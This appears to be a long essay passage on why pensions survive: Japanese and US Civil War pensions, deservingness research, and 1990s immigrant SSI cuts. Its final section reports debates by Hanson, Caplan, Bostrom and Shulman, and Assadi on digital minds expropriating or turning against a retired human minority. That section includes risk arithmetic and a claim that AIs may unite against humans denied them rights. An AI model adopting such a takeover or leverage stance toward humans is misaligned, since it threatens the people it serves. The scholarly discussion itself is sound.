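Japan's case is enough to refute the claim that an old electorate always wins higher contributions or more generous pensions. It cannot show how much the voters' age mattered, because there is no otherwise similar country with younger voters to compare it with. Deflation would have blocked the macroeconomic slide whatever the median age, although politicians decided that pensions should not fall in cash terms. One party has also dominated for most of the period, so it is hard to know whether voters accepted the cuts or had no credible alternative. Japan's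 record also doesn't explain why workers keep paying 18.3%. That requires evidence on motives, such as a Japanese experiment on whether the old deserve help.

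## A closed group: US Civil War pensions

A Japanese worker who pays into the pension system expects to draw something from it one day, even if it is less than his parents get. Workers can't expect this when the recipients are a closed group, which no one new can join and which eventually dies out. Americans who came of age after 1865 could never become Civil War veterans, but they still paid pensions to the men who had fought for the Union and raised the rates several times. The last payment went out in 2020.

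Pensions for a closed group should be easy to cut, because nobody votes for them in the hope of joining and the group's own votes dwindle as members die. But closure also limits the cost of raising them. Each new generation of retirees claims any increase in a general old-age pension, whereas an increase for a closed group costs less every year and eventually nothing.

Before the Civil War, the United States had already widened its Revolutionary War pensions in stages. They started with disabled veterans. In 1818 Congress added veterans with nine months' service who needed help, and in 1832, nearly fifty years after the war, it paid remaining veterans who had served six months or more, according to the Social Security Administration. Financial History (2025) describes this gradual widening as a pattern that later veterans' schemes repeated.

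### From war wounds to old age

The Civil War pension law of 1862 covered soldiers disabled by their service and the dependants of those who died. A totally disabled private got $8 a month, about 30% of an unskilled labourer's earnings (Costa 1998, *Pensions and Politics*). Congress raised the amount for men unfit for any manual work to $24 in 1872 and $30 by 1883, nearly a labourer's wage. Pensions were partly a recruiting tool for a war that had become unpopular (Essential Civil War Curriculum, *Civil War Pensions*), so the men who enlisted could fairly say the government had made them a promise.

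Later laws went well beyond that promise. The Arrears Act of 1879 let veterans who had never claimed a pension collect in one lump sum everything they could have drawn since the war. A man who proved he had been eligible for $8 a month since mid-1865 would have received about $1,300, more than three years' wages for a labourer. In 1890 Congress extended pensions of $6 to $12 a month to any Union veteran with 90 days' service who could no longer do manual work, even if the war had not caused his disability. Widows also qualified, but only if they had married before the act passed.

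Officials found it hard to grade the disabilities of ageing men. The Senate Committee on Pensions' *Service Pensions for Certain Defined Soldiers of the Civil War* (1912) recounts how an executive order of March 1904 solved the problem by treating age as a disability. A veteran of 62 counted as half disabled and got $6 a month, and a veteran of 70 counted as totally disabled and got $12. The act of 1907 did not mention disability and paid $12 from age 62, $15 from 70 and $20 from 75.

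A hypothetical northerner born in 1844, who served for 100 days in 1864 and came home unhurt, could not claim a pension under the law of 1862, or in 1890 if he was fit to work. In 1906, at 62, he became entitled to $6 a month, and the following year to $12. Under the scale that the Senate committee drafted in 1912, he would have received $15. By 1926, when he was 82, the U.S. Code set the pension at $65, or $90 for a veteran who was blind or totally helpless. Prices had not quite doubled since 1912, so most of the increase since then was real.

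### A million pensioners

The table uses Costa's yearly figures, which include widows and other dependants. The averages are total cost divided by the number of pensioners.

| | Pensioners | Total cost, $ million | Average per year, $ | Average in 1967 dollars | Share of federal spending, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1866 | 126,722 | 15.9 | 125 | 284 | 3.0 |
| 1879 | 242,755 | 34.5 | 142 | 508 | 12.9 |
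| 1889 | 489,725 | 92.3 | 188 | 698 | 30.8 |
| 1893 | 966,012 | 161.8 | 167 | 620 | 42.2 |
| 1902 | 999,446 | 141.3 | 141 | 544 | 29.1 |
| 1907 | 967,371 | 141.5 | 146 | 522 | 24.4 |
| 1913 | 820,200 | 176.7 | 215 | 725 | 24.7 |
| 1920 | 592,190 | 214.7 | 363 | 604 | 3.4 |

The number of pensioners nearly doubled in the four years after 1889. The average pension fell because the new pensioners received lower rates than men with war wounds. Pensions were a tiny share of federal spending in 1920 because of the cost of the First World War.

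Orloff and Skocpol (1984) estimate in *Why Not Equal Protection?* that about 1910, 56% of elderly native-born white men in the North and 30% of all American men over 65 drew one of these pensions. Costa puts the share at a quarter of all men and women over 64.

Pensions took 42% of federal spending, but the federal government was very small. Orloff and Skocpol put its spending at 2.4% of national income in both 1890 and 1902, so pensions cost about 0.8% of national income in 1890 and 0.7% in 1902. Social Security costs 5.3% today. Split equally, the 1893 pension bill came to about $2.40 per American, or $12 for a family of five, which was around 3% of a labourer's yearly earnings. That was a noticeable amount, but people paid it indirectly through higher prices, because about half of federal revenue came from tariffs and most of the rest from excise taxes.

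### Votes and tariffs

The veterans' main organisation was the Grand Army of the Republic (GAR), which had posts in most counties. *Prejudice and Policy* (Wilson, 2010) reports that its membership grew from 31,016 in 1878 to 397,974 in 1889, and credits the Arrears Act with showing veterans what political pressure could win. From 1883 a GAR committee lobbied Congress on pensions every year. The GAR was allied with pension lawyers, who earned a fee for each claim. One of them, George Lemon, published a newspaper for veterans that campaigned for larger pensions and advertised his business.

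Even counting widows, who generally could not vote, pensioners in 1893 equaled only about 8% of the votes cast in the 1892 presidential election. But they were concentrated in northern states where the two parties had nearly equal support. At a GAR meeting in 1888, a congressman from Indiana said that he and two colleagues had each faced an opposing majority of 1,200 to 1,500 votes until they declared for universal pensions and their opponents came out against the idea. All three won by more than 1,100 votes. He was flattering his audience, though, and three races are weak evidence.

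In 1887, Democratic president Grover Cleveland vetoed a bill that would have given pensions to disabled veterans regardless of how they became disabled. He lost the next election to Benjamin Harrison, who signed the 1890 act. Wilson thinks the veto contributed significantly to Cleveland's defeat. It can't have been the only cause, since the tariff dominated that campaign and Cleveland won more votes nationally than Harrison. A speaker at the 1888 GAR meeting predicted that no president who vetoed such a bill again could be re-elected. Cleveland won the presidency again in 1892, but by then the pensions were law.

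Both parties used the Pension Bureau to win votes. Before the 1884 election, which the Republicans lost, the Bureau's Republican commissioner, William Dudley, told clerks to process claims from Ohio and Indiana first and to reject no claims until after polling day. The proportion of pensioners was higher in Republican counties under the Republicans in the early 1880s, and higher in Democratic counties under the Democrats a few years later. By the late 1890s nearly every veteran who wanted a pension had one, and Costa finds no sign of party influence on what individuals received after that.

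Republicans also liked pensions because they helped protect tariffs. The party wanted high tariffs to shield northern industry, but these raised more money than the government needed, and a surplus was the best argument for lowering them. Pensions used up the surplus. Veterans in turn supported tariffs, because their newspapers warned that without a surplus there would be no money for pensions. Together, tariffs and pensions took money from southerners, recent immigrants and the young, and because tariffs raise the price of necessities, they took a larger share of income from the poor. Costa doubts that the pensions would have been so generous without the surplus. But when the surplus disappeared in the depression of the mid-1890s, the number of pensioners hardly changed, so the surplus helps more to explain why pensions grew than why they lasted.

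### Larger pensions for fewer veterans

The number of pensioners fell by 18% between 1902 and 1913, while the average pension rose by a third after inflation. If the pensions had depended only on pensioners' votes, the average should have fallen as their numbers did. Either taxpayers felt they owed the remaining pensioners more, or raising pensions had become less expensive because there were fewer recipients.

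In 1912 a Senate committee reported on a bill, already passed by the House, that would have paid veterans by length of service alone, at an average extra cost of $56.6 million a year. After asking the Interior Department to estimate the cost of many alternatives, the committee preferred one that combined service with age and cost $20.4 million. It also objected that paying by service alone "smacks too much of the idea of hire", and named "national gratitude" as the idea behind all pension law. Pay for hire is fixed when the work ends, but gratitude can justify paying more as veterans grow old and frail.

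The committee also said openly that it wanted to stay within the government's income, because borrowing to pay for the bill might turn the public against "further future increases". Its estimates show that a promise to a closed group gets cheaper over time. Once the first rush of claims was over, the added cost would fall from $21 million in the third year to $19.2 million in the fourth and $17.4 million in the fifth, or about 9% a year. At that rate the cost would halve in a little over seven years, and the decline would probably speed up as the veterans aged and their death rate rose. Five senators who preferred the House bill argued for haste because veterans were dying. At least 36,000 would die that year, they wrote, so if Congress was going to do anything for them, "now is the time to do it".

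Senator Nathan Bryan of Florida rejected both bills, saying they had nothing to do with principle and were "purely a question of more money". He quoted a GAR lobbyist who had told the committee that proposal 13 was "a little better holdout" than proposal 11. Few of Bryan's constituents had any chance of getting a federal pension. He was one of the few people in the debate who asked the Senate to consider those who had to pay.

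Congress adopted the combination of age and service that May. The spending figures suggest that a roughly fixed budget was divided among fewer people as pensioners died. In 1967 dollars, the programme cost between $505 million and $610 million in every year from 1892 to 1915, although it had a quarter fewer pensioners in 1915 than in 1902. The average pension rose partly automatically, because the 1907 and 1912 scales paid more to older men. But Congress chose those scales, and it could have let spending fall. Low cost made the increases possible, and lobbying and a belief that the country owed veterans a debt probably determined who got the money.

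The U.S. Code (1934) lists further Civil War pension acts in 1918, 1920, 1926 and 1930. By then the GAR's members were very old, and their votes can hardly have been the reason for these acts.

The group was never completely closed, because a young woman could still join it by marrying a veteran after Congress relaxed the rule of 1890. Mose Triplett, who deserted the Confederate army and joined the Union side, married a woman 50 years younger in the 1920s, according to AARP's *Last American to Collect a Civil War Pension Dies at 90*. Their daughter Irene, born in 1930, had a cognitive impairment and qualified for a lifelong pension as the helpless child of a veteran. She received $73.13 a month until she died on 31 May 2020. The last veteran had died in 1956 and the last widow in 2008, according to Military History Matters' *Last person to receive American Civil War pension dies* (2020).

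### Confederate and Black veterans

Confederate veterans were as old and as poor as Union veterans, and had often served longer than the 90-day minimum, but the federal government paid them nothing. The pension law required applicants to swear allegiance to the Union, and officials stopped payments to people they believed had sympathised with the South, according to Prologue Magazine, the journal of the National Archives. The southern states at first provided only artificial limbs and homes for destitute veterans. All eleven had their own pensions by the early 1890s, according to *Civil War Pensions* in the Encyclopedia of Arkansas.

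Those state pensions followed the same pattern of service, families and votes, on a smaller scale. Eli and Salisbury (2015), in *Patronage Politics and the Development of the Welfare State*, found that states introduced and funded them in years when Democratic candidates for governor were in danger of losing, and that the money went to counties where those candidates had lost ground. Congress made Confederate veterans and their widows eligible for federal pensions only in 1958, 93 years after the war, when the cost was negligible.

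Black Union veterans had the same legal rights as white ones but had much more trouble using them. Wilson compared the records of 35,570 white and 5,905 Black soldiers. Before 1890, a veteran had to connect his disability to the war, and the best proof was a hospital record. Army doctors and officers had sent sick and wounded Black soldiers to hospital less often than white ones. Among soldiers who died of their wounds, 64% of the white men had a record of hospital treatment, compared with 33% of the Black men. Many Black veterans also could not read the forms, pay an agent or prove their date of birth.

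The racial gap in approvals widened when officials became more lenient. In the 1880s, the Pension Bureau approved 68% of first claims from white veterans and 28% from Black veterans when the applicant had no wartime medical record. The gap also depended on whether a doctor had to take the applicant's word. For chronic diarrhoea, which the examiner could not see, 74% of white claims and 24% of Black claims succeeded. For heart and circulatory disease, which left visible signs, both rates were about 65%.

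The 1890 act removed the need for wartime records, and within about a year the share of Black veterans without war wounds who drew a pension more than doubled. Even so, from 1890 to 1906 the bureau approved only 36% of Black applicants in the South, compared with more than 70% of white applicants in the North. Many Black veterans died too early to benefit, as only 29% lived to 1900, compared with 45% of white veterans. Black veterans had given the same service and were covered by the same law, but neither party gained much by courting them, and the officials who judged their claims doubted their word.

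### Old people who had not served

Union veterans had four of the five supports that keep ordinary pensions in place. They could vote, and Congress would have had to repeal a law to end their pensions. Around 36% of northern men of military age had served, so a large part of the next generation of northern taxpayers had a father or an uncle on the rolls. Most northerners also accepted that the veterans had earned the money. The missing support was that taxpayers did not expect to receive the pension themselves. The case is good evidence that a pension can last for many decades without that expectation when the group is fairly small and the tax is hard to see. It is weaker evidence of general consent, because white southerners, who had no such family ties and did not accept that Union service had earned a pension, were outvoted.

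Few old Americans without a war record received aid. In Massachusetts in 1910, only 3% of people over 64 received poor relief and another 3% lived in almshouses or private homes. Reformers tried to extend the veterans' claim to civilians, and one wrote of an "army of labor" whose members had also served their country. In 1909 a congressman who had been a labour leader unsuccessfully proposed an "Old Age Home Guard", in which poor people of 65 and over would enlist as privates, draw a pension and report once a year on the state of patriotism in their neighbourhood.

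Historians disagree about why other old people did not get a similar pension. Orloff and Skocpol argue that middle-class reformers associated Civil War pensions with corruption and feared that a general pension would give party bosses more favours to hand out. Skocpol suspects that thousands, or conceivably tens of thousands, of the pensioners of 1910 were bogus, according to the Social Security Administration's *Civil War Pensions*. Costa finds little sign of widespread fraud in the pension records, and argues that reformers would hardly have compared workers to veterans if veterans' pensions had disgusted the public. In her view, the civilian old were too few and too poorly organised to win a pension, and paying all of them would have cost too much. The veterans' budget of 1910, spread over everyone aged 65 and over, would have given each person $38 a year, while the average older veteran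 or widow got $152.

The same budget could have paid about $152 a year to the poorest quarter of the elderly, a group roughly as large as the older pensioners. Costa doubts that voters would have accepted this, because the poor inspired less sympathy than veterans did. As veterans died, money gradually became available, and the reformer Isaac Rubinow predicted that it would pay for a national old-age pension while barely disturbing the budget. Congress created no federal pension for other old people until 1935, although the government ran a surplus in every year of the 1920s.

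## Deservingness studies and the exclusion of foreigners

Union veterans drew federal pensions that other old Americans, however poor, did not get. Social scientists have since studied deservingness, meaning how the public judges which groups merit help. In these studies, the public rates old people high and immigrants low. People who are both old and foreign are therefore a good test of whether voters and governments support the old for their age or for something that usually goes with it.

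### Concern for four groups

In 1999 and 2000, respondents to the European Values Study reported how concerned they were about the living conditions of old people, sick and disabled people, the unemployed and immigrants. Van Oorschot (2005), in *Immigrants, Welfare and Deservingness*, used the answers from 18 countries to examine whether immigrants had become Europe's new undeserving poor. Respondents were most concerned about old people, followed closely by sick and disabled people. They were less concerned about the unemployed and much less concerned about immigrants, who came last in every country, according to van Oorschot (2008), in *Solidarity towards immigrants in European welfare states*.

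People in poorer countries, and in countries where people trusted each other and the state less, drew sharper distinctions between the groups. Van Oorschot (2016), in the Hungarian edition of an earlier article, reports that neither the type of welfare state nor the amount it spent made a difference. Old people therefore don't seem to owe their high rank to generous pension systems. But the survey asked only about concern, and someone can worry about pensioners without wanting to pay them more.

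Van Oorschot drew on earlier studies to explain the ranking with five criteria:

- Control: people deserve more help if they are not to blame for needing it.
- Need: they deserve more if they have little else to live on.
- Identity: they deserve more if they seem to belong to the same group as the person judging them.
- Attitude: they deserve more if they are grateful and do what officials ask.
- Reciprocity: they deserve more if they have given something in return, or will do so later.

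Old people do well on nearly all of these criteria. Nobody chooses to age, most old people have worked, and almost everybody has old relatives. Van Oorschot expected immigrants to do worse than the other three groups on every criterion. Since old people meet most of the criteria, a ranking can't show which criteria people are using. Someone who supports pensioners because they worked, rather than because they are old, should care less about a pensioner who never did.

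### Experiments with invented claimants

Researchers can separate the criteria by describing an invented claimant and varying one detail at a time, such as his efforts to find work or his country of birth. They randomly assign each respondent one version, so a difference in average answers between versions measures the effect of that detail.

Reeskens and van der Meer (2019), in *The Inevitable Deservingness Gap*, asked 23,000 Dutch people what unemployment benefit various claimants should get. The claimant's efforts to find work and his responsibility for losing his job mattered most, and foreign origin came third. Immigrants with favourable traits still ranked below natives with the same traits. The study measured reciprocity by what claimants were doing to find work, so it provides little evidence about past contributions.

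Magni's *Boundaries of Solidarity* (2022), which deals with contributions more directly, used survey experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Italy to examine what reduces discrimination against immigrants. The divide between natives and immigrants remained fundamental. Contributions do affect whether people would admit immigrants to the welfare state. A book from Catalunya Europa, a foundation in Barcelona, reports an experiment in three countries in which natives were less willing to grant full social rights to immigrants who cost the state more than they paid in. The book points out that this standard is hard for newcomers on low wages to meet. Many native pensioners would not meet it either.

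Few of these experiments vary the claimant's age, but there is related evidence from a very different setting. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, collected about 40 million decisions from an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Sparing the young over the old was one of the three strongest preferences. The players were volunteers, probably younger than the general public, and their choices were very different from deciding who deserves a pension. But the result makes it unlikely that people rank the old first because they value them more in general. More likely, they assume that old people can't earn a living and have already done their share of work.

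### Working-age opinion in Japan

Goerres, Karlsen and Kumlin argued in 2020 that appeals to deservingness do little to change support for the old, because people take their merit for granted. Kweon and Choi (2022), in *Deservingness Heuristics and Policy Attitudes toward the Elderly in an Aging Society*, found otherwise in a survey experiment in Japan. Working-age people were considerably less willing than older people to support government help for the elderly. The strongest opponents were younger people with secure jobs and advanced skills, who pay the most into the system and gain relatively little from it.

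Kweon and Choi then varied how they described old people. Among working-age respondents, stressing old people's economic need alone did not raise support, but stressing both their need and their efforts to support themselves by working did. Younger people with secure jobs responded most to this information. Those in a weaker economic position supported spending on the old whatever they read, which Kweon and Choi attribute to these respondents expecting to need the help themselves. Sympathy for anyone short of money would explain it equally well.

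The experiment recorded people's answers just after they read a description, and it concerned help for the elderly in general, so it bears only indirectly on pensions. The result is also awkward for pensions, which pay people who have stopped working. Still, it weakens the claim that people support the old automatically. In Japan, the workers who pay the most are the least enthusiastic, so goodwill towards the old probably isn't what keeps them paying their pension contributions.

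### Welfare chauvinism

In 1990 the political scientists Jørgen Goul Andersen and Tor Bjørklund tried to explain the rise of the Progress Parties in Denmark and Norway, which had started as protests against taxes and had turned against immigration. Many of the parties' voters liked the welfare state but thought it should be for "our own", an attitude the two researchers called welfare chauvinism. The term has since broadened a little. *The ethnic penalty in welfare deservingness* (Naumann et al., 2024) defines it as excluding a country's permanent non-native residents from its benefits and services.

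Although Europeans tend to rank immigrants last in deservingness, few want to exclude them permanently, and many would accept a fairly short record of contributions as enough for equal rights. The European Social Survey asked in 2008 and 2016 when immigrants should get the same rights to benefits as citizens. In both years, roughly four in ten respondents said immigrants should first work and pay taxes for at least a year. About three in ten would make them wait for citizenship, and fewer than one in ten would never grant them equal rights.

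Many people also hold mistaken beliefs about immigrants. In *Immigration and Redistribution* (2023), the economists Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed more than 20,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Americans thought on average that legal immigrants were about 36% of the population; the true figure was about 10%. In all six countries, respondents believed immigrants were less educated, more often unemployed and more dependent on benefits than they really were. Asking people about immigration before asking about redistribution made them less supportive of redistribution. Telling them how hard immigrants work raised support, but not if they had first answered detailed questions about immigrants. Correcting mistaken beliefs may therefore do little when thinking about immigration itself lowers support for redistribution.

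Magni combined surveys from OECD countries with an experiment on a representative sample of Italians. He found that high inequality made people more supportive of redistribution, but only when natives received it (*Economic inequality generates selective solidarity that penalises immigrants*, LSE, 2020). Native pensioners could gain from this attitude, since voters who hold it favour spending on groups they consider their own.

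Some scholars feared that immigration would undermine support for the welfare state as a whole. Alesina and Edward Glaeser compared 56 countries and found that the more racially divided ones spent less on social programmes. Peter Taylor-Gooby repeated the analysis for 22 rich countries and, van Oorschot notes, no longer found the relationship once he left out the United States. In Europe, the presence of immigrants has so far had no clear effect on total welfare spending.

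Immigrants of working age also help to pay for pensions, which might improve public attitudes towards them. *Pay-As-They-Get-In* tested this in Italy and Spain with a video about pay-as-you-go pensions and population ageing. Viewers learned how the system works, but attitudes to immigrants improved only among those who did not support populist, anti-immigrant parties.

### Old, poor and foreign in the United States

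Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is an American benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. Unlike Social Security, it requires no contributions. In 1982, noncitizens made up 6% of the people who received it because of their age. By 1995 their number had grown from 92,000 to 459,000, or 32% of the total, according to *Noncitizens and the Supplemental Security Income Program* (Parrott, Kennedy and Scott, 1998). One in five noncitizen recipients had applied within a year of becoming a legal resident. Many members of Congress concluded that immigrants were bringing their parents to America to retire on public money.

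This was true of some immigrants but unfair to most. Friedland and Pankaj (1997), in *Welfare Reform and Elderly Legal Immigrants*, estimate that 1.1 million legal immigrants were 65 or over in 1995. More than half had arrived over twenty years earlier, and only 22% had arrived after turning 65. Three-quarters had worked long enough to earn Social Security.

The welfare law that Bill Clinton signed on 22 August 1996 barred most noncitizens from SSI, including those who already received it. The Congressional Budget Office expected nearly 500,000 of about 750,000 noncitizen recipients to lose it a year later. Cuts for legal immigrants accounted for 44% of the savings the office forecast from the whole law, although immigrants were a small part of the welfare population. The law exempted refugees in their first five years, members and veterans of the armed forces and their close families, and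 permanent residents with 40 quarters of work, which takes at least ten years. Congress did not change Social Security, as KFF's *Economic Status of the Elderly Legal Immigrant* notes. A poor immigrant who turned 65 in 1996 with ten years of work therefore kept his pension and could still claim SSI, while one with nine years had no pension and lost SSI.

In early 1997 the Social Security Administration wrote to warn recipients that they could lose SSI. The National Council on Disability's *Impact of the Welfare Reform Legislation on Legal Immigrants with Disabilities* describes panic among recipients and fears of a wave of suicides. Some nursing homes began turning noncitizens away. Republican governors, including George W. Bush of Texas and Pete Wilson of California, lobbied Congress to relent, and many states feared having to look after people who lost SSI. Immigrant groups publicised frail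 recipients' cases, and Clinton made relief for immigrants a condition of a budget deal.

Noncitizens could not vote in federal elections, but their relatives often could, and many immigrants were applying for citizenship. Republicans came to fear losing votes if they refused to restore the aid, according to the Los Angeles Times article *GOP May Agree to Restore Some Noncitizen Aid*. Clay Shaw, a Florida congressman who had led the 1996 reform, said that even people who opposed the benefit would not want to watch recipients "pushed out in the street". He had first offered $2 billion to soften the cut. Party leaders raised the sum to $6 billion and then to $10 billion, but that plan would still have cut off old people who were not disabled.

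The final law, in August 1997, protected all legal immigrants who had been receiving SSI when Clinton signed the 1996 restrictions, including those who qualified by age. The White House's Domestic Policy Council estimated that 420,000 people regained disability and health benefits, at a cost of $11.5 billion. In 1998 Congress extended the protection to about 3,400 people whose immigration status was doubtful. Vialet and Eig (1998) report in *Immigration-Related Welfare Provisions in 105th Congress Legislation* that these changes, together with food stamps for some immigrants, gave up more than half of the savings expected from the 1996 restrictions. No noncitizen who had received SSI before the reform lost eligibility because of it.

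Most of these recipients lacked the supports that protect ordinary pensions. They could not vote, they had contributed too little to claim they had earned the money, and no native-born taxpayer could expect to become one of them. Their only legal protection was a statute that Congress had already repealed. Their families and state governments with a financial interest in the outcome helped. But the visibility of the loss was probably decisive, because politicians would have had to answer for thousands of destitute old people at once.

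Immigrants who had not yet claimed fared much worse. The table shows the rules that the three laws left in place.

| Poor noncitizen aged 65 or over | Right to SSI |
|---|---|
| Already received it on 22 August 1996 | Keeps it |
| Lived legally in the country on that date but did not receive it | Only if blind or disabled |
| Arrived later as a permanent resident | Only after becoming a citizen or having 40 quarters of work, which can include a spouse's |
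| Refugee | For seven years, then usually only as a citizen |
| Veteran, or a veteran's spouse | Yes |

A healthy immigrant who had lived legally in the United States since 1990 and turned 65 in 2000 without a long enough work record could get no benefits, however poor he was. He would have qualified if he were disabled. Europeans rank the old slightly above the disabled, but Congress did the reverse for foreigners and stopped treating old age by itself as a reason to help them. The exemption covered only existing recipients. Shaw told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Social Safety Net for Immigrants Safe*, that he was content to protect them as long as new immigrants could not join the group.

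Congress also shifted the cost to families. Relatives who sponsor an immigrant must now sign a legally binding contract to support them, and officials count the sponsor's income when the immigrant applies for SSI. The time limit was severe for refugees, who often have no sponsor. About a decade after the reform, roughly 12,000 refugees and other humanitarian immigrants had lost SSI because they had not become citizens in time, according to CBPP's *Loss of SSI Aid is Impoverishing Thousands of Refugees*.

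### Residence and contributions

Denmark's tax-funded basic pension makes a milder version of the same distinction. Danish citizens qualify after living in the country for three years between the age of 15 and pension age. Citizens of countries outside the European Union generally need ten years, including the last five before pension age. The amount rises with length of residence, and a full pension requires living in Denmark for nine-tenths of the years between 15 and pension age. With a pension age of 67, a Dane with only eight years of residence gets about a sixth of the full pension, while a non-EU citizen with eight years gets nothing. After twenty years, both get about 43%. Residence thus substitutes for contributions, and foreigners can become members by staying long enough.

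Foreigners gain more pension rights from contributions than from old age. A legal immigrant with ten years of covered work in the United States earns Social Security under the same formula as a citizen. EU countries add together a worker's insured periods in different member states and pay the pension wherever in the Union the worker retires. The laws that grant these rights apply regardless of nationality, so the rights do not depend on native voters' sympathy for the recipient.

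Foreigners without legal status cannot draw Social Security while in the United States, although many pay into it. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank, estimated that unauthorised immigrants paid $25.7 billion in Social Security taxes in 2022. Legal residents can lose their pensions too, as Nestor did when the government deported him.

The tax and spending law of July 2025 went further. It ended eligibility for Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65, for refugees, people with asylum and several other groups of legal immigrants, even if they had paid Medicare taxes for decades. They can regain it by becoming permanent residents or citizens. Congress gave people already enrolled 18 months before their coverage stopped, whereas in 1997 it had permanently exempted existing SSI recipients. These immigrants had contributed far more towards their benefit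 than most SSI recipients, but they were a smaller group and attracted much less public attention.

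## Arguments by analogy: humans as retirees among digital minds

The noncitizens who kept SSI in 1997 were a small minority, but some had relatives who could vote, and many could still become citizens. Some writers on the future of AI have imagined humans as a minority with fewer such advantages, in a society made up mostly of digital minds. These are AI systems or software emulations of human brains that act as independent agents and may hold rights. They would do nearly all the work, and biological humans would live as retirees do now. Nobody has observed such a society, so every claim about it is an inference.

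### Hanson's analogy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the comparison in 2009 in "Prefer Law to Values", a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had been to a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought missed the point. He wrote that people who had to emigrate would look for a country with friends, cheap goods and safety from theft, rather than judge it by its answers to a survey of values. If they were retiring, they would hardly care whether anyone there valued their skills. He argued that humans will be in that position once robots are vastly more capable than people, and that they will most need laws that robots also use to settle disputes among themselves.

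Hanson developed the idea in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by emulations, which he calls ems. MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) gives his main estimates. Most ems would be copies of a few hundred very productive humans, and they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Most would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. The rest would have careers of perhaps a century, as they experience it, and would then have to retire to a slower speed. The whole era might last only a year or two by the calendar. Humans would lose their jobs quickly but grow richer as a group, because they would own the assets from which the new economy grew.

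According to the book, workers today don't kill retirees and take their possessions because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone uses, and because workers have social ties to retirees. Hanson admits that workers also expect to retire, whereas ems don't expect to become human, but he argues that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. In *Retiring Humans* on Overcoming Bias, he wrote that when he put the comparison to about 70 retired people, many still thought that only empathy protected them.

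### Savings and pensions

Hanson's humans live on their investments, but real retirees get much of their income from transfers. A digital majority would have to seize shares to cut off shareholders' income, but it could ruin pay-as-you-go pensioners just by ceasing to pay contributions. Hanson seems aware of this gap, since he advises making sure that everyone has assets or insurance before ems arrive. His analogy applies least well to people who own little besides a claim to a state pension.

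If humans owned most of the wealth, rich humans could pay the pensions of poor ones without help from digital minds. But governments could also tax that property. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends his claim that taxes can't discourage retired humans from working. A government that wanted to raise revenue with the least loss of output would then have reason to tax idle humans first. In an online debate about the pensioner comparison, one commenter predicted that AIs would vote for land and property taxes too high for humans to survive.

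If digital minds did pay, the cost would depend on how many there were and how cheaply they lived. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year. One human then costs as much as 120 digital minds. Suppose digital workers earn just enough to cover their own running costs, and there are 1,000 of them for each human. By the formula for pay-as-you-go finance, a pension that keeps a human alive needs a contribution rate of

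$$c = \frac{1}{1000} \times 120 = 12\%,$$

close to the American payroll tax. With 100 workers per human, the rate would be an impossible 120%. Even 12% is too much for workers who earn only enough to keep running, so the tax would have to fall on land, hardware or better-paid minds.

Shulman and Bostrom think wages could well fall that low, because software is easy to copy and new copies would compete for work until natural resources ran short. Copying would also make demands for transfer payments "effectively insatiable". In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), a list of tentative claims, they conclude that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction. A pension paid only to humans would be much cheaper, but it would treat minds differently according to what they are made of, which they generally oppose.

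### Caplan's arithmetic

The economist Bryan Caplan attacked Hanson's argument on Econlib (2016). Ems would live through millennia in one human year, he pointed out, so many generations of them would have a chance to turn on humans. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating them, the risk would be around 40% a year. That figure implies about 100 generations:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%.$$

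Ems running at 1,000 times human speed would go through only about 40 generations of 25 years in a calendar year, which lowers the yearly risk to 18%. The risk over ten years is still 87%.

Hanson replied that Caplan had read him as more reassuring than he was. He had called a human retirement "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling people not to worry, and he had said he knew little about what would follow the em era. His reply did not dispute the figures in Caplan's calculation. Caplan answered on Econlib that the calculation implied humans would probably be wiped out about a year in, and asked what was wrong with it.

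The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the risk stays the same in every generation. A rule that has lasted for fifty generations may be harder to break than a new one. If the risk began at 0.5% and fell by 1% of its value each generation, the chance of expropriation ever happening would be about 39%, roughly what Caplan's figures give for a single year. Caplan himself expects people to copy docile workers who would pose no serious threat, but Bostrom and Shulman share his concern about speed. They argue that if wars, revolutions and expropriations sped up in step with digital minds, one human lifetime would contain an implausible number of them. They conclude that humans would need an extremely stable peace and lasting economic protection.

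A figure of 0.5% per generation looks optimistic for pensions. Germany's scheme survived hyperinflation and the Depression, but its pensioners lost heavily each time, so a pension can suffer serious damage far more often than it disappears.

### Why non-workers keep what they have

In the same online debate, one participant compared humans with farm animals, which cannot resist and have no property. Another asked why, in that case, society doesn't dispossess pensioners, disabled people or rich people who live on capital. Others answered that workers expect to become old and feeble, and that non-workers often have working relatives who care about them. Families protested, for example, when the Nazis murdered disabled people. Someone also replied that young people would struggle to organise against the old, who hold a lot of power. That person thought that, of these three protections, only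 the difficulty of organising might carry over to AIs, and not for long.

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, makes the most developed argument that this protection would extend to humans among digital minds. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to allow it, and Alaska could not win a war. He thinks the main reason is that people elsewhere would fear being next and stop working and investing. He notes that industrial output fell by 80% when the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories. He argues that if AIs could own property, they would have the same reason to leave humans' property alone, even after humans had nothing left to sell.

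Assadi accepts that this fails if one AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else, or if AIs cooperate well enough to do without property rights. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%. AIs might also protect property only among themselves. A reader of Hanson's blog had raised this danger, noting that robots could easily organise around the line dividing them from humans. Assadi replies that most such lines never lead to war, and that AIs are more likely to unite against humans if humans deny them rights.

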